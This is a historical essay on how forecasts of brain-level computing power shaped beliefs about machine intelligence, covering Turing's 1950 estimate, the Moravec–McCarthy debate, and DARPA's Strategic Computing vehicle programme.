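# How forecasts of brain-level computing power shaped computer scientists' beliefs about machine intelligence

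## How a hardware forecast of machine intelligence works, and Turing's example of 1950

A hardware forecast of machine intelligence predicts that computers will match the human mind at about the time they match the human brain in raw computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation a brain performs, compares that with the computers of the day, and projects the growth of computing power to find when computers will reach the brain's level. Computer scientists have made such forecasts since 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing published one. Colleagues who found the dates convincing have mostly trusted the steady growth of hardware, while those who did not have mostly pointed to the programs they were struggling to write.

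### Three inputs and a logarithm

The method needs three numbers. R, the brain-equivalent estimate, is the computing power needed to do what a human brain does, usually in operations per second (older texts often count in MIPS, millions of instructions per second). C is the power of a computer that one can buy today at some fixed price. T is the time in which that power doubles at the same price. Closing the gap takes log2(R/C) doublings, so

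wait = T × log2(R/C)

and the date at the end of the wait is a hardware projection.

A forecaster in the year 2000 might put the brain at R = 10^14 operations per second and a good personal computer at C = 10^9. The ratio is 100,000, or 16.6 doublings, which would take about 25 years at 18 months each (until 2025) or 33 years at 24 months each (until 2033). In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, the database researcher Jim Gray (1999) used the same R but thought a personal computer was a million times slower than a brain. That makes C only 10^8 and adds another 3.3 doublings, or five years at the faster rate. The price of the machine matters even more. Gray estimated that the biggest supercomputers of 1999 were only about thirty times slower than the brain, so with the same R and an 18-month T, a forecast for supercomputers gives a date more than twenty years earlier than one for desktop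 machines.

T usually comes from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and people now also use the name for the falling cost of computing in general. But the formula requires the doubling time of price-performance, or computing power per dollar, which has changed over time. Gray gave Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. For price-performance he distinguished three periods: a doubling every seven years before the transistor, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. In the large servers he knew best, he attributed the yearly doubling to hardware improving by 60 per cent a year and software by 40 per cent. Hardware improvements alone would have doubled price-performance about every 18 months.

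R is by far the least certain of the three. J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI* (2007), in a passage the Foresight Institute republished in 2009, shows how a forecaster estimates it. The brain has up to 10^11 neurons, each with up to 10^4 connections, firing up to 100 times a second. Multiplying these gives 10^17 operations per second. Hall divided this by ten, to 10^16, because the figures are all upper limits and the brain does not run at full capacity. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who had made his first estimate in the 1970s, worked instead from programs that reproduce known functions such as early vision, and Hall averaged his published figures to 10^13.5. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, held that existing machines were fast enough, which Hall recorded as 10^11.

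Here is what those disagreements do to the date, starting from C = 10^9 in 2000:

| R (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Date at 18 months | Date at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 6.6 | 2010 | 2013 |
| 10^13.5 | 14.9 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 10^14 | 16.6 | 2025 | 2033 |
| 10^16 | 23.3 | 2035 | 2047 |
| 10^17 | 26.6 | 2040 | 2053 |

The estimates in the first column differ by a factor of a million, but the dates differ by only thirty or forty years because the wait depends on the logarithm of R. Raising R a thousandfold adds only ten doublings, or about 15 years at 18 months each. This is a large part of the method's appeal, since a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain and still name a date within a working lifetime. An error in T matters more over a long projection because the wait is proportional to T, and nothing guarantees that T will stay constant. Gray pointed out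 that *E. coli* bacteria double every 20 minutes until something stops them. Hall assumed growth of 10^2.5 per decade, a doubling about every 14 months, and from a 2007 computer at 10^11 he reached 10^16 in the late 2020s. That was close to 2029, the year the inventor Ray Kurzweil had derived from his own curve of computing costs.

### Hardware by a date, intelligence by a date

A hardware forecast of machine intelligence combines two claims. The first is that machines of a given price will reach brain-level computing power by a certain date. The second is that machines able to do what people do will follow soon after. The first claim implies nothing about machine intelligence without the second, and it can be right to the year even if the second is wrong by decades. People can easily mistake good evidence for the first claim as support for the second.

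Hall soon thought the hardware in his own forecast was within reach, but he had no program to run on it. In 2007 he expected a $1,000 machine with 10^13.5 operations per second around 2020. By 2009 graphics cards offered a couple of trillion operations per second for about $500, and he judged that a hobbyist could already assemble such a machine. On those figures it would have taken sixteen cards and about $8,000, well above the price in his forecast. He wrote that he would be happy to try to build an AI on one, at least as far as the raw MIPS went. But working algorithms for general intelligence, which he had said in 2007 did not exist, were still missing.

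Gray also saw a gap between computing power and intelligence. If the brain performs 10^14 operations per second and supercomputers were within a factor of thirty of that, intelligence ought to appear in them "any day now (just kidding)". He concluded that the field was missing something very fundamental and that existing software was not on track to pass Turing's test within a decade.

A common criticism of existing software was that it was brittle, meaning that it tended to fail abruptly on cases slightly outside those it was built for. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) applied the word to programs that are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and that usually do not detect when a case is beyond their limits. His example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on meningitis and on bacterial infections of the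 blood. Each of its rules had a pattern to match against the facts about a patient and an action to take if the pattern matched. Within its intended use, MYCIN outscored medical students, interns and practising physicians, and it equalled specialists.

But if a user entered the fact that the patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then, because the diarrhoea needs treatment too. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death. McCarthy granted that a physician would presumably know better, so the program might still be useful to one. The case is still a problem for the second claim, because a computer a million times faster would have produced the same prescription, only sooner.

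### Turing's estimate of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

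The 10^9 counts binary digits, because Turing defined storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a machine can take. In modern units it is 125 megabytes. The computer then running at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits, or 20 kilobytes. (An itemised example in the same paper adds up to 174,380.)

Turing derived 10^9 from estimates of the brain's storage, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the lower values, and supposed that most of the storage held visual impressions and only a very small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking. He would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9, "at any rate against a blind man". That is half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 2 × 10^9. Turing gave no source for the range, and the last step down to 10^9 is a guess about how much of the brain's storage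 is used for vision. His R also differs from the later ones in measuring memory, and only the memory that one task requires.

Turing thought machines probably did not need to be any faster, because the parts comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells. He was comparing one component with one cell. Later forecasters multiplied by all the cells working at once, which made the brain far faster than early computers. ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, executed fewer than 10,000 instructions per second, ten orders of magnitude below Gray's figure for the brain.

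Turing did not state a doubling time, but his numbers imply one. Going from a store of 165,000 to one of 10^9 takes 12.6 doublings, or one every four years for fifty years. He thought a store of 10^7 quite practicable with the techniques of 1950, and from there a doubling every seven and a half years would be enough. The industry moved much faster than either pace. By 1999 a typical computer had the capacity, so Gray called Turing's technology forecast "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic". (Gray misremembered the range for the brain, giving it as 10^12 to 10^15 bytes.) He called the forecast of intelligence optimistic, because the conversational programs of the day were a long way from passing Turing's test. Although the hardware had arrived without the intelligence, he renewed the forecast of intelligence for another fifty years, arguing that computers were nearing parity with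 simple brains.

Turing wrote that engineering advances would probably be adequate and that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty workers, working steadily for fifty years, might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That is three thousand worker-years, enough to fill a store of 10^9 digits if each person works 333 days a year, which suggests that he pictured people writing the entire contents of the store by hand. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He had tried teaching one such machine, but admitted that his method was "too unorthodox for the experiment to be considered really successful".

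### The reception, and the remark of 1952

Turing's best-known British critics objected on grounds other than storage. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, recounts that the physicist and computer pioneer Douglas Hartree had objected since 1946 that these machines could do only what their operators instructed them to do. More memory would not answer that objection, and Turing replied with the idea of a learning machine. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet out of emotions it felt. In the United States, McCarthy and Claude Shannon objected in the 1950s that a machine with a big enough dictionary of ready-made replies could pass the test without doing anything one would call thinking. The dictionary would have to be astronomically large, so this is an objection to the test in principle and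 hardly applies to a machine with 10^9 digits of storage.

Gonçalves doubts that Turing meant his prediction as a literal forecast. He reads the test as a thought experiment and the prediction as propaganda for machine intelligence. On this reading, the fifty years and the 30 per cent of mistaken identifications are round numbers that stand for a coming change in how people talk. Turing did concede that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and his friend Robin Gandy also called the paper propaganda. The reading fits the storage figures less well, because Turing derived them from stated premises.

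Within about a year, Turing sounded less sure about both the hardware and the programs. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves prints, he wrote that the difference between machine and brain was largely a matter of quantity. But he thought a machine would probably need immensely more storage than anyone had, "and possibly more than we shall ever have". He added that perhaps the capacity would come but people "just won't find an appropriate programme".

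In January 1952 Turing publicly gave a longer estimate, in a BBC discussion with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. It was broadcast on 14 and 23 January, according to the Turing Digital Archive's record of *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952). In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes him as expecting it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". He had also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about speed, since his 1950 paper held that existing speeds would do. When Newman pointed out that the Manchester machine could analyse chess completely if given thousands of millions of years, Turing answered that all the real technical difficulty lay in this "time factor". Newman was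 talking about exhaustive search, which a cleverer program might avoid, so Turing's answer is not quite a call for faster computers.

Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing predicted a pass around 2000, which seems too strong. Turing's 1950 forecast did set a low bar, since the machine had only to fool an average interrogator three times in ten after five minutes of questioning. That forecast is consistent with his 1952 remark if a longer, more searching examination is much harder to pass. But the 1950 game did not bar any questions either, and his estimate went from "about fifty years" to "at least 100" in under two years. A BBC producer who met Turing in 1950 suspected that a poor reception for the paper was making him "excessively cautious".

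According to HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend*, researchers at UC San Diego claimed in 2025 that OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 had effectively passed the test. If they are right, a machine passed 25 years after the date in Turing's paper and 27 years before the earliest date he gave on the radio.

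## Moravec against McCarthy at Stanford, 1974 to 1978

Turing wrote in 1950 that machines probably did not need to be any faster, and John McCarthy still held that view 25 years later. His student Hans Moravec concluded the opposite while working on robot vision at Stanford. Moravec wanted a vehicle to steer around obstacles by comparing pictures from a television camera. The laboratory's computer was a PDP-10 from Digital Equipment Corporation, then the standard machine for AI research. It ran about a million instructions a second and cost about half a million dollars new. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that even simple stereoscopic vision showed that the PDP-10 was far too slow for real-time vision, and that the work of the whole nervous system had to be even further out of reach.

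McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, according to a later statement by Moravec quoted by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016). Moravec called the goal "then-plausible". The decade had passed without such a machine by 1974, when Moravec, by his own account, first wrote down his estimate of the computing power needed. McCarthy thought the field lacked ideas, while Moravec thought it needed about a million times more computing power.

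### How Moravec reached a million

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, started from the eye, because physiologists had studied the layers of nerve cells near the retina in some detail. The cells there carry out simple local operations on the image, such as picking out edges or motion. He assumed that the rest of the visual system works as hard as the retina does, and estimated its total output in three steps:

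1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million pixels.
2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that applies one simple operation, so the brain applies about a thousand operators to each image.
3. The eye can process about ten images a second.

Human vision therefore applies 10,000 simple operators to million-pixel images every second.

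Moravec estimated the computer's speed from one such operator, a filter that subtracts the local average from each pixel so that sharp changes stand out. In tightly written machine code, the PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to apply it to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture, about 16 times as large, would take 160 seconds. By this measure, the brain was 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast as the PDP-10. Moravec then reduced this figure because a flexible program need not apply every operator to every part of every picture. He called the reduction an order of magnitude, though it was a factor of sixteen, and put the visual system at "a mere 100,000 PDP-10 equivalents".

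He checked this with a measure that ignores what a machine is computing. A rock computes very little, he reasoned, because anyone can predict its next state, whereas a device that computes a lot keeps changing in complicated and unexpected ways. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its "compute power" in bits per second is

CP = log2(N) / t

In one microsecond, the PDP-10 could execute one of 2^5 instructions on one of 2^4 accumulators (the registers that hold numbers during arithmetic) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits per instruction and 27 million bits per second. But many instructions give the same result in any order. Moravec assumed the worst case, in which order never matters, and subtracted 18.5 million bits, the logarithm of the number of ways to order a million instructions. This left 8.5 million, which he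 rounded up to 10^7 after allowing for disks. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second.

The ratio is about four million, which Moravec described as "about a million". It covers the whole brain, while the 1.6 million covers only vision. The two results agree if vision takes up between a fortieth of the brain (with his discount) and two-fifths (without it), so this is a loose check. Unpredictability of any kind also raises the score, so a generator of random noise would score very well.

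Moravec saw that the size of the gap depended on how the computer was used. Programs in interpreted Lisp, the usual language of AI research, would need 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s as programs in machine code. Taking the machines apart and rewiring their components for a single task would require far fewer. By his measure, the roughly 100,000 switching devices in a processor could reach 10^12 bits per second if rewired for each new problem, equal to the output of the 100,000 PDP-10s he had allotted to human vision. Most of the gap therefore came from using a general-purpose machine that is easy to reprogram. This complicates any brain-equivalent estimate, because the computing power a task requires depends on how efficiently it is implemented.

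### Flight, prices and a plan on the scale of Apollo

Moravec had two reasons to expect machine intelligence once computers were powerful enough. One was that intelligence had evolved separately in octopuses and squid, in birds, and in mammals. As an example of octopus intelligence, he described a film in which an octopus, after many failed attempts, pulls the cork out of a fishbowl to get at the lobster inside. He thought that if evolution had produced intelligence several times under tight constraints, engineers should manage it "in short order".

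His other reason was an analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people achieved it. He argued that an aircraft with too little power for its weight, such as Samuel Langley's steam-powered machines, is "heartbreakingly difficult" to design. With enough power, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can then refine the aerodynamics by experimenting with bad aeroplanes. Moravec compared AI researchers to engineers trying to design the best possible aeroplane from first principles, with no engine to test it on. He claimed that most AI problems already had known "brute force solutions", meaning methods that substitute large amounts of computation for cleverness, and that researchers were spending their time looking for less computationally demanding methods that might not exist. More power would let them compare rival schemes by experiment. It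 would also make better compilers and mathematical software possible, which would speed up the research.

Moravec's analogy between computing power and engine power assumes that a crude design already exists. A powerful engine can make even a shingle fly, though badly. Moravec likewise needed programs that would work, even if badly, on a fast enough machine.

Moravec projected that a million dollars would buy computing power equal to a human's by 1986. In 1976 about $1,000 would buy a processor and memory somewhat less powerful than his PDP-10, and he estimated that a million such machines would match a human. A million dollars bought only a thousand of them, so the price had to fall a thousandfold. The price of an electronic function had been falling tenfold every five years, or halving about every 18 months, and at that rate the fall would take fifteen years, until 1991. Moravec expected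 it to take ten, with a hundredfold fall in the first five years and the usual tenfold fall in the next five. He expected the faster fall because microprocessors were about to go into stoves, washing machines and cars, and prices had plunged before when transistor radios and pocket calculators opened mass markets.

To make the machines work together, Moravec adapted a sorting network by the engineer K. E. Batcher. The network could deliver messages between any of the processors, and would cost about as much as the processors themselves. He also sketched a parallel version of Lisp, and admitted that his software outlines were "only partly baked".

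In 2004 Moravec recalled a much more expensive plan. He said he had proposed in 1974 to connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, reaching about 10^12 operations per second, in an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme. It would have taken about ten years and a few billion dollars. The two budgets can be reconciled, because a million machines would have cost a billion dollars at the 1976 price of $1,000 each, and the essay's million dollars is the price after a decade of waiting. Under the Apollo plan researchers would also have begun sooner, using the growing computer as a platform on which "to evolve the algorithms".

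By the end of the 1970s, Moravec could see that nobody would fund such a project. His price forecast failed too. In 2004 he credited a cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes at Virginia Tech with the record low price for a supercomputer, about six million dollars for more than 10^13 operations per second. By that figure, a million dollars did not buy 10^12 operations per second until the early 2000s, more than fifteen years later than he had forecast, and by then he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold. AI laboratories lagged even further behind than the market. Their machines stayed at about one MIPS until around 1990, because falling prices brought them cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

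### Why colleagues did not see it

In a closing section titled "Bombast", Moravec raised the objection that other researchers should have noticed such a severe shortage of computing power. He wrote that early AI researchers had often worried that their machines were too small, but had hoped that clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. Computers then improved tenfold every five years while results stayed "embarrassingly sparse", and people stopped mentioning the problem. He blamed their silence on wishful thinking, a sense that nothing could be done, and the fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding.

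Moravec also complained of "scientific snobbery". He thought many of the field's most influential people wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, expecting that once they found the laws of intelligence, building the machine would be trivial. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket builders Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had first looked for universal laws of rocket construction. He did not accuse anyone of snobbery by name, and McCarthy appears only in the acknowledgements.

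Some evidence supports the charge that AI researchers had settled for small computers. In *Intelligent Machines*, Moravec (1977) noted that the largest scientific computers, which physicists and chemists used heavily, were about 100 times as fast as his model of the PDP-10 and sold for around $10 million. That was about 20 times the PDP-10's price. Such a computer would still have been a thousand times too slow for vision by his own estimate.

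### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy replied within three weeks, in a file dated 29 May 1976 and titled *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy 1976). He doubted the essay's conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. (A billion PDP-10s would perform about 10^15 operations per second, ten times the highest figure for the brain in Moravec's 2004 account.) McCarthy also thought that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision".

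Together, these opinions imply that more hardware was neither sufficient nor necessary for machine intelligence. They also imply that a hardware forecast could not predict when it would arrive, because such a forecast assumes that intelligence requires a fixed amount of computation. McCarthy thought the amount depended on a program nobody had written, and that it might be small enough for a PDP-10.

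He then conceded that the "shortest path" to artificial intelligence "may well include" the millionfold increase that Moravec proposed. This gave Moravec much of what he was asking for in practice, since Moravec had never claimed that methods that needed less computing power were impossible. He had called the search for them honourable but slow.

McCarthy argued that animals having nerve nets was no reason to build them, because evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. Moravec had written that modern humans were probably not the most individually intelligent animals on the planet, and McCarthy replied that they probably were. He called the speculation about intelligent conflict between sperm whales and giant squid "far out".

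McCarthy shared what he called the general optimism, but he rejected as "simply false" the claim that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions. He argued that if Moravec had a brute-force solution to vision, he could demonstrate it on one picture, because a slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, given enough memory and time. By Moravec's own estimate, the brain applies a thousand operators to each image, and each operator takes the PDP-10 160 seconds. A single picture should therefore take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the KL-10, a faster model of the PDP-10, the job would take 32,000 seconds.

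McCarthy could have asked for more, because he left out the discount. He did object that a factor of sixteen was too small a saving for not having to apply every operator everywhere, but his figures do not include even that much. The second column of times applies it:

| Machine | All 1,000 operators on one picture | With Moravec's discount of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 (KA model) | 160,000 seconds (44 hours) | 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) |
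| KL-10 | 32,000 seconds (8.9 hours) | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) |

Storage was not a serious obstacle. Moravec had warned that a million-pixel picture might not fit in the machine, and at eight bits per pixel it would fill most of the PDP-10's 9.4 million bits of memory. But by his figures, a disk could read or write such a picture in little more than a second, while each operator took 160 seconds to compute. He could also have used a 256-by-256 picture, on which a thousand operators would take less than three hours even without the discount.

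The test is therefore a very strong objection to the claim about brute force. Nobody could run the thousand operators overnight because nobody knew what most of them were, and a machine a million times faster would not have supplied the missing ones.

The test is much weaker evidence against Moravec's other argument, that researchers need computing power to discover what works. One run is enough to demonstrate a finished program, but researchers may fail hundreds of times before they find it. A hundred trials at 44 hours each would occupy a PDP-10 for six months, with no one else using it. This doesn't show that faster trials would have led anyone to the right operators, though McCarthy had already conceded that they might.

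### What Moravec changed

Moravec kept the disputed sentence. It appears word for word in the September 1977 version and in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), a popular account he had first dated 21 July 1976. Neither McCarthy's figure of 160,000 seconds nor the demonstration McCarthy asked for appears beside it.

Moravec seems to have read McCarthy's comments. In 1977 he changed his claim that humans were "probably" not the most intelligent animals to "perhaps" not. McCarthy had asked whether a question about what giant squid could do was rhetorical, and Moravec added that hardly anyone had observed these animals. He also added that anything evolution has produced cannot be impossibly difficult to design, which looks like a reply to McCarthy's remark about evolution and design.

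Moravec came closest to answering the test in a new paragraph about his vehicle. His programs computed only what they needed to track objects from one picture to the next and judge their distance, but still took several minutes per picture. He often had to process tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped, so each experiment took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, stretching a run to days or weeks. Some of these ideas needed hardly any new programming. For instance, the vehicle took a picture every two feet, and he was almost certain that taking them closer together would improve its performance.

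This is better evidence than the 1976 essay offered, because it concerns a specific improvement that Moravec knew how to make but his computer was too slow to run. It supports the claim that slow machines were holding back his research, but not the claim about known solutions, since pictures taken closer together would have helped the vehicle track obstacles without helping it recognise what it saw.

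### McCarthy's later view, and the Einsteins

McCarthy did not change his mind. In slides from March 2004, he answered "Sure" to the question of whether people would ever reach human-level AI, and called understanding intelligence a difficult scientific problem of a kind that people had solved before (McCarthy, 2004). Three years later, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, he wrote that in his opinion the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them" (McCarthy, 2007). He was still defending the machines of 1977, which Moravec had complained about. Nobody has written a program that would show whether those machines were fast enough.

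McCarthy also distrusted success through heavy computation. He wrote that when a computer needs a lot of computation to do a task as well as a person, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do it efficiently. Moravec had listed among the field's successes a chess program that won the Minnesota Open in March 1977, and had noted that its computer was about 20 times as fast as earlier chess machines. McCarthy used chess as his example of computation substituting for understanding, and thought that better understanding would let people build equally good programs that computed far less. Moravec would have been satisfied with a machine that won by brute force, but McCarthy would have taken it as a sign that the scientific work was unfinished.

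McCarthy also wrote that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, and he concluded that nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive.

A joke attributed to McCarthy about how many great scientists machine intelligence would take exists in at least two versions. Moravec remembered McCarthy asking for "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, lists 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects, and dates the joke to 1978. Neither identifies the original essay or talk, so the wording and the date are both doubtful. Guillén Torres also presents the remark as a resigned admission that McCarthy had to give up on his purist idea of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the "Sure" of 2004. If the longer version is genuine, McCarthy included a very large budget but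 did not specify whether he would have spent it on computers.

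## Faster machines and brittle programs in the government projects of the 1980s

Moravec never got his million processors, but by 1984 two governments were funding parallel computers for artificial intelligence, and both had set speed targets for them.

Japan's trade ministry began the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its planners wanted computers that could converse, translate and reason from large stores of knowledge. They set a target of 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second. They counted each inference as 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so the target was equivalent to 10^10 to 10^12 instructions per second. By measuring speed in inferences, the planners assumed that thinking consists mostly of logical deduction from stored facts.

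A sceptic writing in The New York Review of Books expected the Japanese to build "some remarkable hardware", but thought they had very dim prospects of giving it "judgment" or "understanding" in the usual sense of those words. This prediction was roughly right. The project had built several parallel inference machines by the time it wound down in the 1990s, but nobody had a program that enabled them to understand a conversation.

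### From a corridor to a trillion operations per second

*Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, proposed spending about $600 million over five years on "machine intelligence technology". The programme lasted ten years and cost a billion dollars, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. DARPA chose three military applications: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help command an aircraft carrier's battle group. It then worked out which abilities each application would need and how much computing power each ability would take.

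| Function | What it had to do | Speed DARPA estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle vision | Interpret the scene at up to 60 km/h | 10 to 100 billion instructions per second (elsewhere, a trillion operations) |
| Vehicle navigation | Plan and correct a route using 6,500 rules | 7,000 rules per second |
| Speech | Recognise 10,000 words from any speaker | 20 billion instructions per second |
| Natural language | Converse with a 15,000-word vocabulary | 1 billion operations per second |
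| Battle management | Run expert systems totalling 20,000 rules | 10 billion instructions per second |

The most powerful conventional computers of 1983 ran at 30 to 40 MIPS. Existing expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second.

DARPA got the vehicle figures by scaling up laboratory programs. In one university experiment, a robot cart navigated corridors with obstacles, taking 15 minutes to analyse the scene after every metre. For the cart to move at walking pace, the program would have to run about a thousand times faster. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so it would need the program to run 15,000 times faster. Moravec recalled that AI laboratories were stuck at one MIPS. If the cart's computer ran at that speed, the vehicle would need 15 billion instructions per second, which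 is within DARPA's first range.

The higher figure of a trillion presumably allowed for more complex scenes and for other tasks along the way. DARPA added that affordable machines ran at less than 100 million operations per second and would have to become a million times faster, but a trillion is only 10,000 times 100 million. A millionfold increase would give a trillion if the starting point were one MIPS (a million instructions per second), about the speed of the specialised AI computers then on sale. Moravec had asked for the same increase in 1976, but for a whole human mind.

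Setting a target this way shows how fast a computer must be to finish an existing program in time, but not whether the program would recognise a road. DARPA knew that existing vision software worked only in narrow domains, and it scheduled improvements, from simple terrain with crude objects in 1986 to reconnaissance in changing surroundings in 1992. But it thought that progress in vision for navigation had been "severely constrained by lack of adequate computing hardware". Members of a Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Pentagon, also thought autonomous vehicles would need small computers with massive processing power.

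DARPA thought circuit technology would make single-processor machines at most 20 to 30 per cent faster each year, which means a doubling every 2.6 to 3.8 years and a thousandfold gain in 26 to 38 years. That was too slow for its plans, so it planned to use many processors working at once. By the end of the decade it wanted a signal-processing machine that could perform a trillion operations per second, take up at most 15 cubic feet and use at most a kilowatt. The largest supercomputers passed a trillion operations per second only in the second half of the 1990s, and none of them would have fitted in a vehicle.

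### The autonomous land vehicle

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, describes how the vehicle's schedule was set. Clint Kelly, who ran the vehicle programme, and Ronald Ohlander, who ran the AI research, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. Kelly thought the answers were too cautious and "added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and he settled for a schedule he considered too easy and they considered too hard.

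In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract. Soon afterwards DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one planned. The new parallel computers were not ready, so Martin bought most of its components off the shelf. The vehicle carried a VICOM image processor, a simple parallel device, and several single-board computers that Roland and Shiman call "essentially personal computers". The main one was built around Intel's 80286 chip.

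Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), in *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration*, described the system for which they were responsible at Martin. It worked in three stages:

1. The vision software enhanced the picture from a colour video camera, traced the edges of the road with a method from the University of Maryland, and calculated a line of points down the middle.
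2. The reasoning software compared each new set of points with earlier ones. If they looked unreliable, it substituted a guess from stored data. Otherwise it used them to plot a path.
3. The control software compared the vehicle's position with the path and corrected the steering and speed.

In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of mostly straight, paved road in 1,060 seconds, an average of about 3.5 km/h. Roland and Shiman report that it drove 870 metres of this under visual control, more than the required 75 per cent. The reasoning software overrode the vision software 18 times.

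The vehicle moved about 860 times as fast as the corridor cart, with a computer far less powerful than DARPA thought it needed. This was possible partly because Martin had an easier problem. The vehicle only had to find the two edges of a road, with no obstacles to avoid. The Maryland researchers had also found ways to skip unnecessary calculation. The result supports McCarthy's point that the computing power a task requires depends on the program, but it provides little evidence about the harder driving DARPA had in mind.

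The second demonstration, in November, was more demanding. The vehicle had to reach 10 km/h on a straight road, take a sharp bend at 3 km/h, stop at a junction, turn round and drive back, guided by vision throughout. Martin added a laser range finder, and the vehicle passed. But it often behaved erratically, which engineers blamed on the complexity of running 25,000 to 30,000 lines of code on ten processors.

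The road-following software could work one day and fail the next. It could distinguish pavement from the dirt beside it until heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the pavement. Shadows, asphalt patches and the glitter of low autumn sun on polished pebbles in the tarmac also caused problems. At Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers were testing a smaller vehicle for the same programme, the software sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads because both had firm, straight edges. The researchers resorted to marking the roads with masking tape.

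Martin's engineers had hoped for a single road-following method but found they needed several. The first worked in the laboratory but not outdoors, where it sometimes produced a road that folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed the ground was flat, which made it fast but inaccurate. A third could handle hills but not bends. The fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, so Martin had to postpone it.

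The fourth method is good evidence that hardware was holding the project back, since the engineers had a better program and could not use it. The problems with shadows and dirt are evidence that researchers also didn't know enough about vision, which a faster computer alone would not have fixed. A faster computer might have helped them find a better edge detector, as Moravec had argued. The 1985 demonstrations could not test this, because the vehicle never had the machines that DARPA considered necessary.

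Those machines were also slow to reach the vehicle for reasons unrelated to engineering. DARPA had contracted for the vehicle before most of the vision research it was supposed to use, and some of the research contracts came a year later. Martin spent much of its time preparing for demonstrations and chose conservative technology to avoid a public failure. It had more than 200 possible computers to compare for later versions and did not finish the comparison until 1986. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, Gwern calls the results of the whole programme mixed and suggests that many of its goals were premature.

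### Why the rules broke, and three cures

DARPA had opened its case for the programme with an example of a brittle machine. In a recent conflict, one side had a computerised radar that could follow aircraft through evasive manoeuvres. The other side owned the same radar and worked out how to beat it by sending aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but programmers had to write and test it at home and fly it out, which took several days.

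DARPA presented expert systems as the solution because people could change their rules quickly. That is faster than rewriting a radar program, but it helps only after someone has noticed the failure. It would not have helped the first time the four aircraft split up. Expert systems could also be brittle, as MYCIN was when it prescribed two weeks of antibiotics for cholera.

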